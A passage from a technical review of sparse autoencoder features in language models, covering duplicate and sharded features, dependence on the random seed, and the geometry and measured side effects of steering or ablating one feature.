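Some dictionaries also contain several features that write almost the same vector. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, looked for these across more than 600 dictionaries. They counted two features as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least about 0.7. They also ranked features by dominance, a feature's average share of the total activation on an input.

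The most dominant quarter of features had more redundant partners than the rest in 71.5% of dictionaries. In the median dictionary, a feature in this quarter had 1.64 times as many as the average active feature. The language models were small by current standards, with at most 2.7 billion parameters. If the pattern holds in larger models, a researcher who chooses a feature because it is strongly active is more likely than average to choose one with a near-duplicate.

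Training doesn't remove these duplicates because they can fire on different inputs. Suppose one feature writes a direction for colour in legal documents and another writes the same direction in fiction. Only one is active at a time, so the pair uses no more active features on any input than a single colour feature would. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. In a dictionary of about 65,000 features for the small model Pythia-160M, they found one feature that fired on "the" and another that fired on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, but their encoder directions had a similarity of only 0.21. In the test data, the features fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together.

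A model's activations tend to cluster around a common average direction, so an encoder direction must be nearly perpendicular to that average or its feature would fire on almost everything. This shifts encoder directions away from the concepts they detect. Training also tends to remove features with matching encoders, because they would fire together and merging them into one feature that writes the sum of their vectors would usually lower the penalty. Zhang and Wang therefore measure redundancy by what features write, using their decoder directions, rather than by when they fire.

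Absorption is another reason to prefer decoder directions. In the table above, the fully absorbed pair has a decoder similarity of 0.71 but an encoder similarity of −0.71, so a search by encoder direction would treat two features that share half their content as near opposites.

However, a decoder similarity of 0.7 is not enough to show that two features are duplicates. Fully absorbed pairs, with a similarity of 0.71, would also pass that cutoff, and so would a broad feature and one of its split versions if a dictionary contained both. Zhang and Wang try to separate sharding from absorption by looking at where the features fire. In 21.5% of the similar pairs, the two features fired in largely separate places, which they associate with sharding. In 15.3%, one feature fired mostly within the other's range, which they consider compatible with absorption. But in Chanin and colleagues' toy model,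 the broad feature does not fire when the narrow one does, so that pair would count as firing in separate places. The 21.5% could therefore include absorption as well as duplicates.

### Do close features have similar meanings?

All three causes give neighbouring features some shared content, so we expect their meanings to be related. Zhang and Wang tested this by converting each feature's automatic label into a vector that summarises its meaning, then comparing the similarity of the labels with the similarity of the decoder directions. The two tended to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.42 (1 would mean that both measures put the pairs of features in the same order). This is a clear trend, but too weak to predict the meaning of a particular neighbour. Poor labels probably make the relationship look weaker than it is.

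O'Neill and colleagues found two kinds of exception. One came from their astronomy dictionaries, which all had a feature for Luminous Blue Variables, a type of unstable massive star. Two other features in the largest dictionary also had this feature as their nearest match in the smaller dictionaries. One was for Lyman Break Galaxies, which are very distant, and the other was for Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi models, which describe a universe whose density varies from place to place. Astronomers abbreviate the three topics as LBV, LBG and LTB, and O'Neill and colleagues suspect the similar acronyms explain the grouping.

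The directions were highly dissimilar, though. The two new features had no good match in the smaller dictionaries, and the star feature was only the least bad match. The case therefore provides little evidence about features whose directions are close.

The other exception is that some pairs of very close features have little meaning in common. O'Neill and colleagues trained separate dictionaries on astronomy and computer science abstracts, using the same embedding model for both, and compared them. They found ten such pairs with cosine similarities above 0.95, including "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and "Subgraphs and their representations".

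These pairs also had an average activation similarity of 0.91, so both features responded to texts in much the same way. Perhaps both detect something general, such as a part within a larger structure or just the prefix "sub-", and their labels differ because they describe what that looks like in each field. Less similar pairs sometimes had more compatible labels. For example, eight astronomy features about machine learning had an average similarity of 0.59 with their closest matches in computer science, but swapping in the computer science labels made predictions of the astronomy features' activity only slightly worse.

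The pairs in both examples come from different dictionaries, so they are not neighbours in the sense that matters for an edit. Informal searches within single Gemma Scope dictionaries have also found close pairs with seemingly unrelated labels. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, the closest pair had a similarity of 0.92, with one label about weather and the other about scientific terminology. At layer 20, two features for the word "the" had a similarity of 0.83, but an even closer pair had labels about research methods and programming. Features with opposite meanings were about as similar as random pairs, rather than pointing in opposite directions. The labels were again generated automatically, so some mismatches may come from bad descriptions.

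A high cosine similarity is a good reason to check whether two features are related. The check has to use the texts that activate them, because labels can describe the same feature in different ways or different features in the same way.

### Does a neighbourhood belong to the model or to the dictionary?

The random seed sets the starting point for training a dictionary. If a dictionary just listed the model's own features, changing the seed would make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two dictionaries of 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order and only the seed changed.

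They then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs to make the average similarity as high as possible. They did this once with encoder directions and once with decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features passed. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% passed.

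The share of features found in only one dictionary fell slowly as the number of dictionaries grew. With nine seeds for Pythia-160M, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had labels that predicted their activity well, so they weren't all noise, although features shared by more dictionaries were easier to interpret on average.

Overlap was lower in wider dictionaries and higher after longer training. It was also higher in ReLU dictionaries than in TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that over 90% of features were shared. The two main figures come from the outputs of the models' feedforward layers. In two of the three models that Paulo and Belrose compared, overlap was lower in the residual stream.

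This makes it risky to talk about "the" neighbours of a concept. If a feature has a counterpart under a second seed, and its neighbours are as stable as the average feature in Pythia-160M, only about four of its ten nearest neighbours would have counterparts too. Even those four might not stay among the nearest ten, because a similarity of 0.7 means that counterparts can differ in direction by up to 46 degrees. This is a rough estimate, since Paulo and Belrose matched single features and didn't test whether whole neighbourhoods recur. Features for the days of the week could be much more stable than the arbitrary splits that Makelov and colleagues found.

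Agreement between public dictionaries may not be conclusive. According to Paulo and Belrose, the Gemma Scope team used the same random seed for the whole collection, so features might match across its dictionaries partly because training started from the same place.

The broader region may still reflect the model's structure even if its division into features does not. Shi and colleagues report that some studies recover stable subspaces although the individual directions change. In the weekday example, one dictionary might have a feature for each day, while another might have a weekday feature with Monday and Friday absorbed into their own features. Both would cover the same part of the model's activity but give different lists of neighbours for "Monday". Researchers therefore need to state which dictionary a claim about a concept's neighbours comes from, and the claim is much stronger if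 it holds across several seeds.

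## What does the geometry predict for a neighbour when one feature is edited?

The decoder directions alone determine how far an edit to one feature moves the model's activity along a neighbour's direction. When the edited vector goes through the encoder again, whether the neighbour's activation changes also depends on the neighbour's encoder direction, its threshold and the strength of the edit. Two neighbours with the same cosine similarity to the edited feature can therefore respond very differently.

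### The shift along a neighbour's direction

Call the edited feature $f$ and its neighbour $g$, and suppose that both decoder directions have length 1. The dot product $d_g \cdot x$ is the projection of $x$ onto $d_g$, or how far $x$ extends in that direction. Steering adds $\alpha d_f$ to $x$, so the projection becomes

$$d_g \cdot (x + \alpha d_f) = d_g \cdot x + \alpha \cos(d_f, d_g)$$

The shift is $\alpha$ times the cosine similarity, whatever $x$ was. For clamping or ablation, replace $\alpha$ with the change in $f$'s activation.

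If $d_f = (1, 0)$ and $d_g = (0.6, 0.8)$, their cosine similarity is 0.6. An edit with $\alpha = 5$ adds $(5, 0)$ to the vector, which raises its projection onto $d_g$ by $5 \times 0.6 = 3$.

The edit shifts the projection onto $d_g$ by exactly $\alpha$ times the cosine similarity. It doesn't change $g$'s part of the reconstruction, $z_g d_g$, because it leaves $z_g$ alone. Khan and colleagues use a common shorthand, writing that the edit shifts $g$'s reconstruction by approximately that amount, but the projection can rise by 3 while $g$ stays off.

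The formula also assumes decoder directions of length 1. In three of the four dictionaries that Duan studied, the sampled decoder directions all had the same length. In the fourth, for Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation of the lengths was 26% of their mean. When lengths vary, adding $d_f$ once pushes the model further for some features than for others, so the shift has to be multiplied by the length of $d_f$.

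### What the encoder registers

Now pass the edited vector through the encoder again. Call $e_g \cdot x$ the input to $g$, and say that $g$ fires when its input exceeds a threshold $\theta_g$, which absorbs the learned offset. Steering $f$ changes the input by

$$e_g \cdot (x + \alpha d_f) - e_g \cdot x = \alpha \, (e_g \cdot d_f)$$

The cosine similarity of the decoder directions has dropped out. It comes back only if $e_g$ happens to equal $d_g$.

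In the example, let $g$ fire when its input exceeds 2, and compare two possible encoder directions for it.

- The matching encoder is $e_g = (0.6, 0.8)$, the same as $d_g$. Steering $f$ by 5 gives $g$ an input of 3, so $g$ fires.
- The cancelling encoder is $e_g = (0, 1.25)$. It is perpendicular to $d_f$, so steering $f$ gives $g$ an input of 0 at any strength.

The two encoders detect $g$ equally well when it is the only feature present, because $e_g \cdot d_g = 1$ for both. Both cases also use the same decoder directions, $d_f$ and $d_g$, which have a similarity of 0.6. The matching encoder cannot distinguish $5d_f$ from $3d_g$ because it responds only to the projection onto $d_g$, which is the same for both vectors. The cancelling encoder also uses the part of $5d_f$ that is perpendicular to $d_g$, which shows that the vector came from $f$.

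We can separate the two effects for any encoder scaled so that $e_g \cdot d_g = 1$. Write it as $e_g = d_g + u$, where $u$ is perpendicular to $d_g$. Then

$$e_g \cdot d_f = \cos(d_f, d_g) + u \cdot d_f$$

The cosine similarity is the first estimate, and $u \cdot d_f$ is the encoder's correction to it. For the cancelling encoder, $u = (-0.6, 0.45)$ and the correction is −0.6, which removes the overlap exactly. The correction can also be positive, and then $g$ receives more than the cosine similarity alone predicts.

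Spillover on re-encoding can therefore be one-way. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) point out in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that the effect of one feature on another's encoder is directional, whereas the overlap between two decoder directions is symmetric. Suppose $g$ has the cancelling encoder and $f$ has the encoder $(1, 0)$. Steering $f$ by 5 doesn't change $g$'s input, but steering $g$ by 5 raises $f$'s input by 3. The similarity between the two encoder directions doesn't give this effect either, because the effect depends on one feature's encoder and the other's decoder. Multiplying the encoder matrix by the decoder matrix gives the effect for every pair in the dictionary without running the model.

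### Ablating a feature

Suppose a token's activity is $5d_f + 4d_g$, which is the vector $(7.4, 3.2)$. Removing $f$'s part leaves $4d_g$, or $(2.4, 3.2)$.

| | $g$'s input before | $g$'s input after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching encoder | 7 | 4 |
| Cancelling encoder | 4 | 4 |

With the matching encoder, ablating $f$ lowers the reading for $g$ from 7 to 4, but $g$'s real contribution is 4 both before and after. The extra 3 units in the first reading came from $f$.

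The table's values hold if the ablation removes the right amount, which means $f$'s activation must be 5. An encoder with direction $(1, -0.75)$ gives this activation. If $f$'s encoder were $d_f$ instead, the activation would be 7.4, and ablation would subtract $7.4d_f$ and leave $(0, 3.2)$. The projection onto $d_g$ would then fall to 2.56, so the edit would have removed some of $g$'s contribution along with $f$'s.

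An encoder that overcounts also gives a poor reconstruction whenever both features are present, so training tends to correct it. Costa and Tolooshams worked out how this can happen for a fixed set of active features, assuming their activations are close to the best possible for the decoder. If the encoder must equal the decoder, with length 1 and no offset, training pushes features that fire together towards right angles to each other. A less constrained autoencoder can keep the overlap and compensate by changing the offset, or the length or direction of the encoder vector.

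These options lead to different results when a feature is edited. In the example, an offset of −3 would give the matching encoder the correct activation of 4 before the ablation. But an offset is a constant, so ablating $f$ would still lower $g$'s input by 3 and its activation from 4 to 1. Only a change of direction can remove the response to $f$ without weakening the response to $g$.

Costa and Tolooshams tested this on autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M. As predicted, the constrained designs reduced overlap mainly between features that fired together, while the freer designs kept more of it. They therefore measure interference by multiplying the cosine similarity of two features by the average product of their activations, which is zero for a pair that never fires together. This measure works well for ordinary text, but steering can switch $f$ on where it would otherwise never fire, including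 where $g$ is active.

Silence on re-encoding is also not proof that an ablation did no damage. Take the fully absorbed pair from the previous section, where a narrow feature carries both the broad direction $a$ and its own direction $b$. The broad feature's encoder is $a - b$ and the narrow feature's decoder is $a + b$, so

$$(a - b) \cdot (a + b) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The decoder directions have a similarity of 0.71, but editing the narrow feature never changes the broad feature's input. If the token's activity is $a + b$, ablating the narrow feature removes all of that activity, including the broad concept. Re-encoding shows no change in the broad feature because it was off before the ablation and stays off afterwards.

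### Why an encoder cannot cancel every overlap

The cancelling encoder works by subtracting $f$'s share from $d_g$ and rescaling the result:

$$e_g = \frac{d_g - 0.6\,d_f}{1 - 0.6^2} = (0, 1.25)$$

If a third feature $h$ has decoder direction $(0, 1)$, steering it by 1 gives $g$ an input of 0.8 with the matching encoder and 1.25 with the cancelling one. Removing $g$'s response to $f$ therefore increases its response to $h$. No encoder direction can avoid both responses, because only the zero vector is perpendicular to both $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and a zero encoder would not detect $g$ either.

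The same limit applies in higher dimensions. To ignore every other feature, $e_g$ would have to be perpendicular to all their decoder directions. When features outnumber dimensions, those directions usually span the whole space, so no useful encoder direction is left. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes a partial solution called explaining away, in which evidence for one feature counts less if other active features already account for it. Given the vector $5d_f$, such a procedure could attribute the whole vector to $f$ and leave $g$ at zero. A standard encoder computes each feature's input with one fixed dot product, so it can't adjust to whichever features are active. *k*-sparse autoencoders, an early form of TopK, have the same problem. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) shows that a single encoding step can find the right active features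 if the overlaps in the dictionary are small enough, which is harder to achieve with close neighbours.

How much overlap is unavoidable? *DB-KSVD* (2025), which presents a method for learning large dictionaries, gives a standard result called the Welch bound. For $n$ features in $d$ dimensions, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two decoder directions is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{n - d}{d(n - 1)}}$$

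The same limit applies when encoder and decoder directions differ. Consider the matrix of all values $e_g \cdot d_f$, with the encoders scaled so that every diagonal entry is 1. The diagonal sums to $n$, but the matrix has rank at most $d$ because the directions lie in a $d$-dimensional space. For any matrix, the square of the diagonal's sum is at most the rank times the sum of all squared entries, so the squared entries must add up to at least $n^2/d$. Subtracting the diagonal's contribution, averaging over the remaining $n(n-1)$ entries and taking the square root gives the Welch bound as a minimum for the root-mean-square response.

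For 16,384 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the minimum is only 0.019. So the shortage of dimensions doesn't force an encoder to respond to any particular close neighbour. The encoder can cancel a similarity of 0.6 with one feature, though its responses to many others then become slightly larger.

Those small responses can still add up. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, analyse a simplified model that reads every feature by projecting onto its decoder direction, with no thresholds. Editing $f$ by $\alpha$ then disturbs the other features by a total squared amount of

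$$\alpha^2 \sum_{g \neq f} \cos^2(d_f, d_g)$$

With $g$ as the only other feature, this is $25 \times 0.36 = 9$, the square of the shift of 3. Miller and colleagues use the sum in an upper bound on the resulting error in the model's output. Under their assumptions, small overlaps therefore guarantee a small error from the edit, but the error may still be small when the overlaps are large.

In a big dictionary, most of the sum may come from features that aren't neighbours. For the refusal features that Khan and colleagues studied in the 16,384-feature dictionary, the mean similarity with the 50 nearest neighbours was 0.194, so those neighbours contribute at least $50 \times 0.194^2$, or about 1.9. If the other 16,333 features had only chance-level similarities, they would contribute about 7.1. But each of them would change very little, and in a real autoencoder a threshold would usually hide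 the change.

### Thresholds and the strength of the edit

The table assumes the matching encoder and no input to $g$ before the edit. It shows the activation of $g$ as a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 2 and as a ReLU feature with an offset of −2.

| Edit strength $\alpha$ | Input to $g$ | JumpReLU activation | ReLU activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
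| 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Below $\alpha = 2/0.6$, or about 3.33, $g$ stays inactive. Just above that point, the ReLU activation rises smoothly from 0, but the JumpReLU activation jumps straight to 2. An experimenter who tried only strengths of 1 and 3 would find no spillover.

The text matters as well. When $e_g \cdot d_f$ is positive, a silent neighbour fires once $\alpha$ exceeds

$$\frac{\theta_g - e_g \cdot x}{e_g \cdot d_f}$$

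If the text already gives $g$ an input of 1.7, an edit of just over 0.5 is enough to make it fire, so weak edits can switch on features that were already close to firing. Contributions from several features can also add up. Two features with a similarity of 0.3 to $g$, each steered by 5, would give the matching encoder a total input of 3. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) makes this point about features in successive layers, where two features that each have a low similarity with a third can jointly make it fire.

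If $e_g \cdot d_f$ is negative, steering $f$ lowers $g$'s input. This can weaken $g$ or turn it off if it is active, but has no effect if it is already inactive. Crowding measures that use absolute values, such as Duan's, treat positive and negative overlap the same.

Thresholds also limit what a linear estimate can predict. Duan approximates the change in another feature as $\alpha$ times the dot product of $d_f$ with that feature's gradient, the direction in which its activation rises fastest. This estimate can also cover features in later layers, where the gradient includes the effect of the layers in between. Within a single layer, the gradient of an active feature is just $e_g$, so the estimate agrees with the re-encoding formula. But the gradient of a silent feature is zero, so the estimated change is zero however strong the edit is. Duan uses the estimate only to motivate the choice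 of predictors.

The autoencoder learns its thresholds from ordinary text, so we can expect them to hide only the overlaps that occur there. Suppose $g$'s threshold is just high enough to keep it silent when $f$ is at its natural maximum and nothing else contributes. If a researcher then clamps $f$ to ten times that maximum, as Templeton and colleagues did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, $g$'s input rises to ten times its threshold.

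A strong enough edit can affect features well beyond the neighbourhood. Suppose there are 16,384 features with random directions in 2,304 dimensions, and each has a matching encoder, a threshold of 2 and no input before the edit. At $\alpha = 20$, a feature needs a similarity of 0.1 to the edited feature to fire. That is nearly five standard deviations above average, so the edit would probably activate no other features. At $\alpha = 50$, a similarity of 0.04 is enough, and about 450 other features would fire. Real thresholds and activations vary, so these numbers are only illustrative, but whenever many features overlap slightly, a stronger edit risks activating hundreds of them instead of almost none.

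TopK autoencoders can produce spillover even when all the feature directions are perpendicular. Suppose $K$ is 2 and the two active features have inputs of 4 and 3. Steering a third feature to 5 pushes the weaker one out of the top two, so its activation drops from 3 to 0 even though its input hasn't changed.

### How far apart are encoder and decoder directions in practice?

Trained encoders often don't closely match their decoders, so the cosine similarity between decoder directions may not be a good guide to re-encoding. O'Neill and colleagues started training with each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, but by the end the mean similarity between the two was only 0.57 in one of their text-embedding dictionaries.

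The match can be closer in a language model's residual stream. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports layer averages of about 0.8 for the Gemma Scope dictionaries on Gemma-2-9B, but about 0.55 in early layers. In Llama Scope, a similar public collection for Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were well below Gemma's at every depth.

Even an alignment of 0.8 leaves a neighbour's input very uncertain. The table shows the lowest and highest inputs that $g$ could receive in the running example, with a decoder similarity of 0.6 and $\alpha = 5$. The encoder is scaled so that $e_g \cdot d_g = 1$.

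| Similarity of $e_g$ and $d_g$ | Lowest input from $f$ | Highest input from $f$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.57 | −2.8 | 8.8 |

The cancelling encoder has an alignment of exactly 0.8 and is at the bottom of its range. The extremes are probably rare because the encoder must tilt directly towards or away from $f$ to reach them. If it tilts in a direction unrelated to $f$, the input stays close to 3.

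Encoders seem to tilt away from their neighbours less than they would if cancelling the nearest one were all they did. In the dictionary that O'Neill and colleagues measured, an encoder's alignment with its own decoder was only slightly worse for features with a very close neighbour. If each encoder only cancelled its nearest neighbour, at similarity $c$, that alignment would be $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, which falls sharply as $c$ approaches 1.

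The size of the gap also suggests that encoders do more than cancel one neighbour. For the refusal features that Khan and colleagues studied at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the average highest similarity was 0.400. Cancelling one neighbour with that similarity would only lower the alignment to 0.92, compared with the typical 0.8. Encoders might be cancelling several neighbours at once. They might also be turning away from the average direction that most activations share, which is the explanation *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives. Turning away from that direction needn't reduce an encoder's response to any particular neighbour, so low alignment is not evidence that the encoder has cancelled its overlaps.

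## How much do other features change when one is steered?

A small push along one feature's decoder direction typically changes a few to a few dozen features in a later layer. Duan measured this in four models and tested whether a feature's geometry predicts how many others will change. In GPT-2 small, steering a feature with close neighbours tended to change more features, but this pattern was weaker in Gemma-2-2B and absent in Pythia-70M. The features that changed belong to a different dictionary from the steered feature, so we don't know whether the steered feature's own neighbours changed.

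### The experiment

Duan sampled 300 features for each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out features that were almost never or almost always active. For each feature, Duan chose 48-token passages from Wikipedia: 16 that activated it strongly, 16 on which it was weak or inactive, and 16 at random. Duan then added the feature's decoder direction once at the last token ($\alpha = 1$), ran the rest of the model and compared the result with an unedited run.

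A second autoencoder, between one and four layers further on, showed which features had changed. Duan monitored a fixed panel of features that are often active (1,024 of them for Llama) and used these measures:

- Crowding is, as before, the edited feature's average cosine similarity with its nearest neighbours. Duan takes absolute values and does not give the number of neighbours.

- The collateral count is the number of panel features whose activation rises or falls by more than 0.05, averaged over the passages.
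- Effect size is the length of the vector of changes in the model's next-token scores, also averaged over the passages.
- Collateral per effect is the collateral count divided by the effect size.
- Stability is the average absolute cosine similarity between the change in scores on each passage and the mean change. It is 1 if the edit always shifts the scores along the same line.

For example, if an edit changes 12 panel features on one passage and 16 on another, its collateral count is 14. With an effect size of 3.5, its collateral per effect is 4.

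In the groups of features that Duan examined most closely, the count was about 12 to 15 in GPT-2 small, 23 to 27 in Pythia and 15 in Gemma. The published averages imply about 3 in Llama. These counts can't be compared between models, because a change of 0.05 may be large in one dictionary and trivial in another.

The edits were also very weak. KL divergence measures how much an edit changes the model's predictions, and is 0 if they stay identical. In the three smaller models, it averaged at most 0.007 in any group, and in GPT-2 small it was 0.000 to three decimal places. An edit strong enough to change what a model writes, such as clamping a feature to ten times its maximum, could have quite different side effects.

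### Does crowding predict the count?

In GPT-2 small, crowding and the collateral count had a rank correlation of 0.466. For data that roughly follow a bell curve, this means the more crowded of two randomly chosen features has the higher count about two-thirds of the time.

Duan then used ridge regression, a linear fit that keeps its weights small, to test how well groups of properties predict the count. Each fit used four fifths of the features and predicted the counts for the rest. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured counts. "All geometry" adds the lengths of the encoder and decoder directions and the similarity between the two. "Direct output effect" describes how the decoder direction would change the next-token scores if it skipped the remaining layers.

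| Predictors | GPT-2 small | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowding alone | 0.433 | −0.054 | 0.172 | not given |
| All geometry | 0.512 | 0.087 | 0.329 | 0.540 |
| Direct output effect | 0.056 | 0.588 | −0.039 | 0.511 |
| Activation strength | 0.301 | 0.019 | 0.293 | 0.247 |
| Everything except activation strength | 0.556 | 0.613 | 0.381 | 0.631 |

Geometry predicts how many other features change in GPT-2 small but hardly at all in Pythia. The sampled features are almost equally crowded in both models (0.390 and 0.369 on average), so high crowding alone is not enough to make geometry predictive. In Gemma, where average crowding is only 0.184, geometry predicts the count little better than activation strength does.

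Much of the Llama figure, which looks like the strongest evidence for geometry, probably comes from differences in decoder length. The decoder directions in Llama's dictionary vary in length, which makes some pushes larger than others. Decoder length correlated with both effect size (0.727) and the collateral count (0.414). When Duan predicted collateral per effect instead of the raw count, the figure for geometry fell from 0.540 to 0.274, just above the 0.230 for activation strength.

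Effect size confounds the raw count in every model, because a feature with a stronger effect on the model tends to change more features whether or not it has close neighbours. Duan used regression to adjust only the stability scores for effect size and activation strength. After this adjustment, geometry still predicted stability in GPT-2 small (0.37) and Pythia (0.50), but only weakly in Llama (0.11) and not in Gemma (−0.08).

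Duan corrected the count of collateral changes in other features only by dividing it by effect size, and only the Llama results include a prediction of that ratio. The GPT-2 correlation of 0.466 uses the raw count, and Duan doesn't report a corrected one.

### Choosing features in advance

Researchers could use these predictions to choose features that steer cleanly without testing each one. To test this, Duan trained a regression on some of the features to predict a score that is higher for features with high stability and low collateral per effect. Duan used the regression to rank features left out of training, then steered the highest-ranked ("clean") and lowest-ranked ("messy") groups on new passages. Each group had 25 to 32 features, all from the middle of the range of predicted effect sizes, to keep the groups comparable.

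The table shows collateral per effect. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ, and it is not corrected for multiple tests. "All but strength" means every predictor except activation strength.

| Model | Predictors | Clean | Messy | Difference | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | Geometry | 3.49 | 4.01 | −13% | 0.020 |
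| Pythia-70M | Geometry | 0.698 | 0.733 | −5% | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Geometry | 0.440 | 0.444 | −1% | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Geometry | 0.221 | 0.267 | −17% | 0.040 |
| Pythia-70M | All but strength | 0.682 | 0.707 | −4% | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | All but strength | 0.433 | 0.450 | −4% | 0.0018 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All but strength | 0.209 | 0.281 | −26% | 0.0001 |

Duan compared clean and messy groups 18 times, including the stability comparisons, so one or two results could easily pass the usual 0.05 cutoff by chance. Duan applied two corrections for this, the stricter Holm correction and the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The Gemma and Llama results with the larger set of predictors remain significant under both. None of the geometry-only collateral results is significant under Holm. The GPT-2 result is significant under Benjamini–Hochberg if we correct for only the eight main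 comparisons, but not if we correct for all 18.

Stability was easier to predict for the clean group in the two smallest models. The clean group scored 0.610 against 0.538 in GPT-2 small, using geometry, and 0.879 against 0.803 in Pythia, using the larger set. Both differences remained significant after correction. The main tests in Gemma and Llama found no significant difference in stability.

Avoiding messy features is also easier than finding unusually clean ones. In Gemma, collateral per effect was 0.433 for the clean group and 0.434 for a random group. In GPT-2 small, it was 3.49 for the clean group and 3.83 for random features, but the difference was not significant.

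Duan repeated the GPT-2 test at steering strengths of 0.5 and 2. The clean group had significantly lower collateral per effect at 0.5 and 1, but not at 2. Its advantage in stability held at all three strengths. At a strength of 1, the clean group's collateral per effect is 1.71 in this test but 3.49 in the main one, and Duan does not explain the difference.

The strength test also suggests that dividing by effect size does not fully correct for differences in effect size. When the strength doubled from 0.5 to 1, the clean group's collateral per effect rose from 0.76 to 1.71. At such low strengths, the effect size should roughly double too, so the number of features counted as changed would have risen about 4.5 times. The 0.05 cutoff can cause this, because a feature that changes by 0.03 at one strength changes by about 0.06 at twice the strength, so it is counted only at the higher strength.

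This matters for the main GPT-2 result because the messy group had an 8% larger effect size, although this difference was not significant. If the ratio kept growing at the same rate, the larger effect size alone would raise the messy group's collateral per effect by about 10%, compared with the measured gap of 15%. The contribution is probably smaller because the ratio levelled off between strengths of 1 and 2, but some of the gap may still be due to effect size rather than geometry.

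The results also depend on the dictionary. Duan repeated the Llama test with dictionaries of about 128,000 features instead of 32,000, both for the edited features and for the monitored ones. Prediction remained useful, and its average advantage over predicting from activation frequency alone, across eight measures of side effects, fell only slightly, from 0.451 to 0.420. But the features predicted from geometry to be clean now had slightly higher collateral per effect than those predicted to be messy (0.270 against 0.254, not significant). With the larger set of predictors, the clean features still had lower collateral per effect (0.248 against 0.293), but the difference was no longer significant.

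### Which features changed?

Duan gives each edited feature one crowding score and one collateral count, so the results don't show how similar the changed features were to the edited one. Even within a single dictionary, a total like this could hide the effect on neighbours. Suppose an edit changes 20% of a feature's 50 nearest neighbours and 0.5% of the other 16,333 features. Each neighbour is 40 times as likely to change as a distant feature, but only 10 of the roughly 92 changed features are neighbours.

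Measuring the changes at a later layer adds another problem, because that layer's dictionary may contain a near-copy of the edited feature. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) describes a feature at layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B with very similar counterparts in adjacent layers. Adding its decoder direction at earlier layers steered the model about as strongly as adding it at layer 28. The residual stream carries an added vector forward, so the vector can often activate features in later dictionaries.

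If Duan steers a feature and its counterpart two layers later becomes more active, the count includes this as a side effect, although it is the intended effect. A later dictionary may also have several features for the same concept, so one edit could add several features to the count. Features with many close neighbours in their own dictionary may tend to have many close counterparts in the later one. Crowding would then correlate with the count even if no unrelated feature changed.

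The panel also leaves out rarely active features. Many close neighbours are narrow features from feature splitting, so their counterparts may be too rare to be on the panel.

### Changes within the same dictionary

In a single forward pass, an edit at one token can change that layer's feature activations only at that token, and the encoder's weights determine the change exactly. Any other effects appear in later layers or in the text the model writes afterwards.

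Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measured how steering with one feature changes the activations of all features on the generated text. They steered Gemma-2-2B with each of the 16,384 features in a layer-12 dictionary and generated 896 short passages per feature. They then ran the passages through the model without steering and used the same dictionary to find the average activation of every feature. Subtracting the averages for unsteered text gave one value for each pair of steered and measured features, about 268 million in all.

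In some of the examples, the features that changed most represented things likely to come next in the text rather than similar concepts. One feature responds to a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it mainly raised features for digits and parts of years, and the month feature itself was not among the ten that rose most. Steering with a feature for "say" raised one for "hello". But steering with a wedding feature raised that feature, along with others for wedding invitations and marriage.

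Common features also changed a lot. In the month example, the feature that changed most has no clear meaning and is active on 45% of tokens. It rose by 4.6, more than three times as much as the next feature. Two very common features also changed the most in the "say" example. Chalnev and colleagues suggest that some features may respond to incoherent text in general, which steering makes more likely. If so, these features could change after almost any strong edit, whether or not they are close to the edited feature.

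In an early experiment on the original 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the same team collected wedding-related features by hand. Starting from one feature, they searched for others with similar decoder directions, and separately for others that changed similar sets of features when steered. The first search found 7 features and the second found 16, with 5 in common. This suggests that two features can have similar effects without similar decoder directions, but the evidence comes from only one hand-picked group.

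### A direct test of near and distant features

Apparently, no published experiment has plotted the change in each dictionary feature against its cosine similarity to the edited feature. Khan and colleagues plan to test in future work whether crowded features have more side effects.

The basic method already exists for ordinary autoencoders. *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* (2021) describes a "latent response matrix", whose entries measure how much changing one of the autoencoder's internal variables alters each of the others after decoding and re-encoding. A version for sparse autoencoders could work as follows:

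1. Choose several hundred features from one dictionary, covering the full range of crowding.
2. For each chosen feature, find its 20 nearest neighbours. Pair each neighbour with a distant feature that is active equally often but whose cosine similarity to the chosen feature is no higher than chance.
3. Steer each chosen feature on the same set of passages. Use several strengths, from a small fraction of its normal maximum activation to ten times that maximum.
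4. Re-encode the edited vectors and record how much each neighbour and each distant feature changed.

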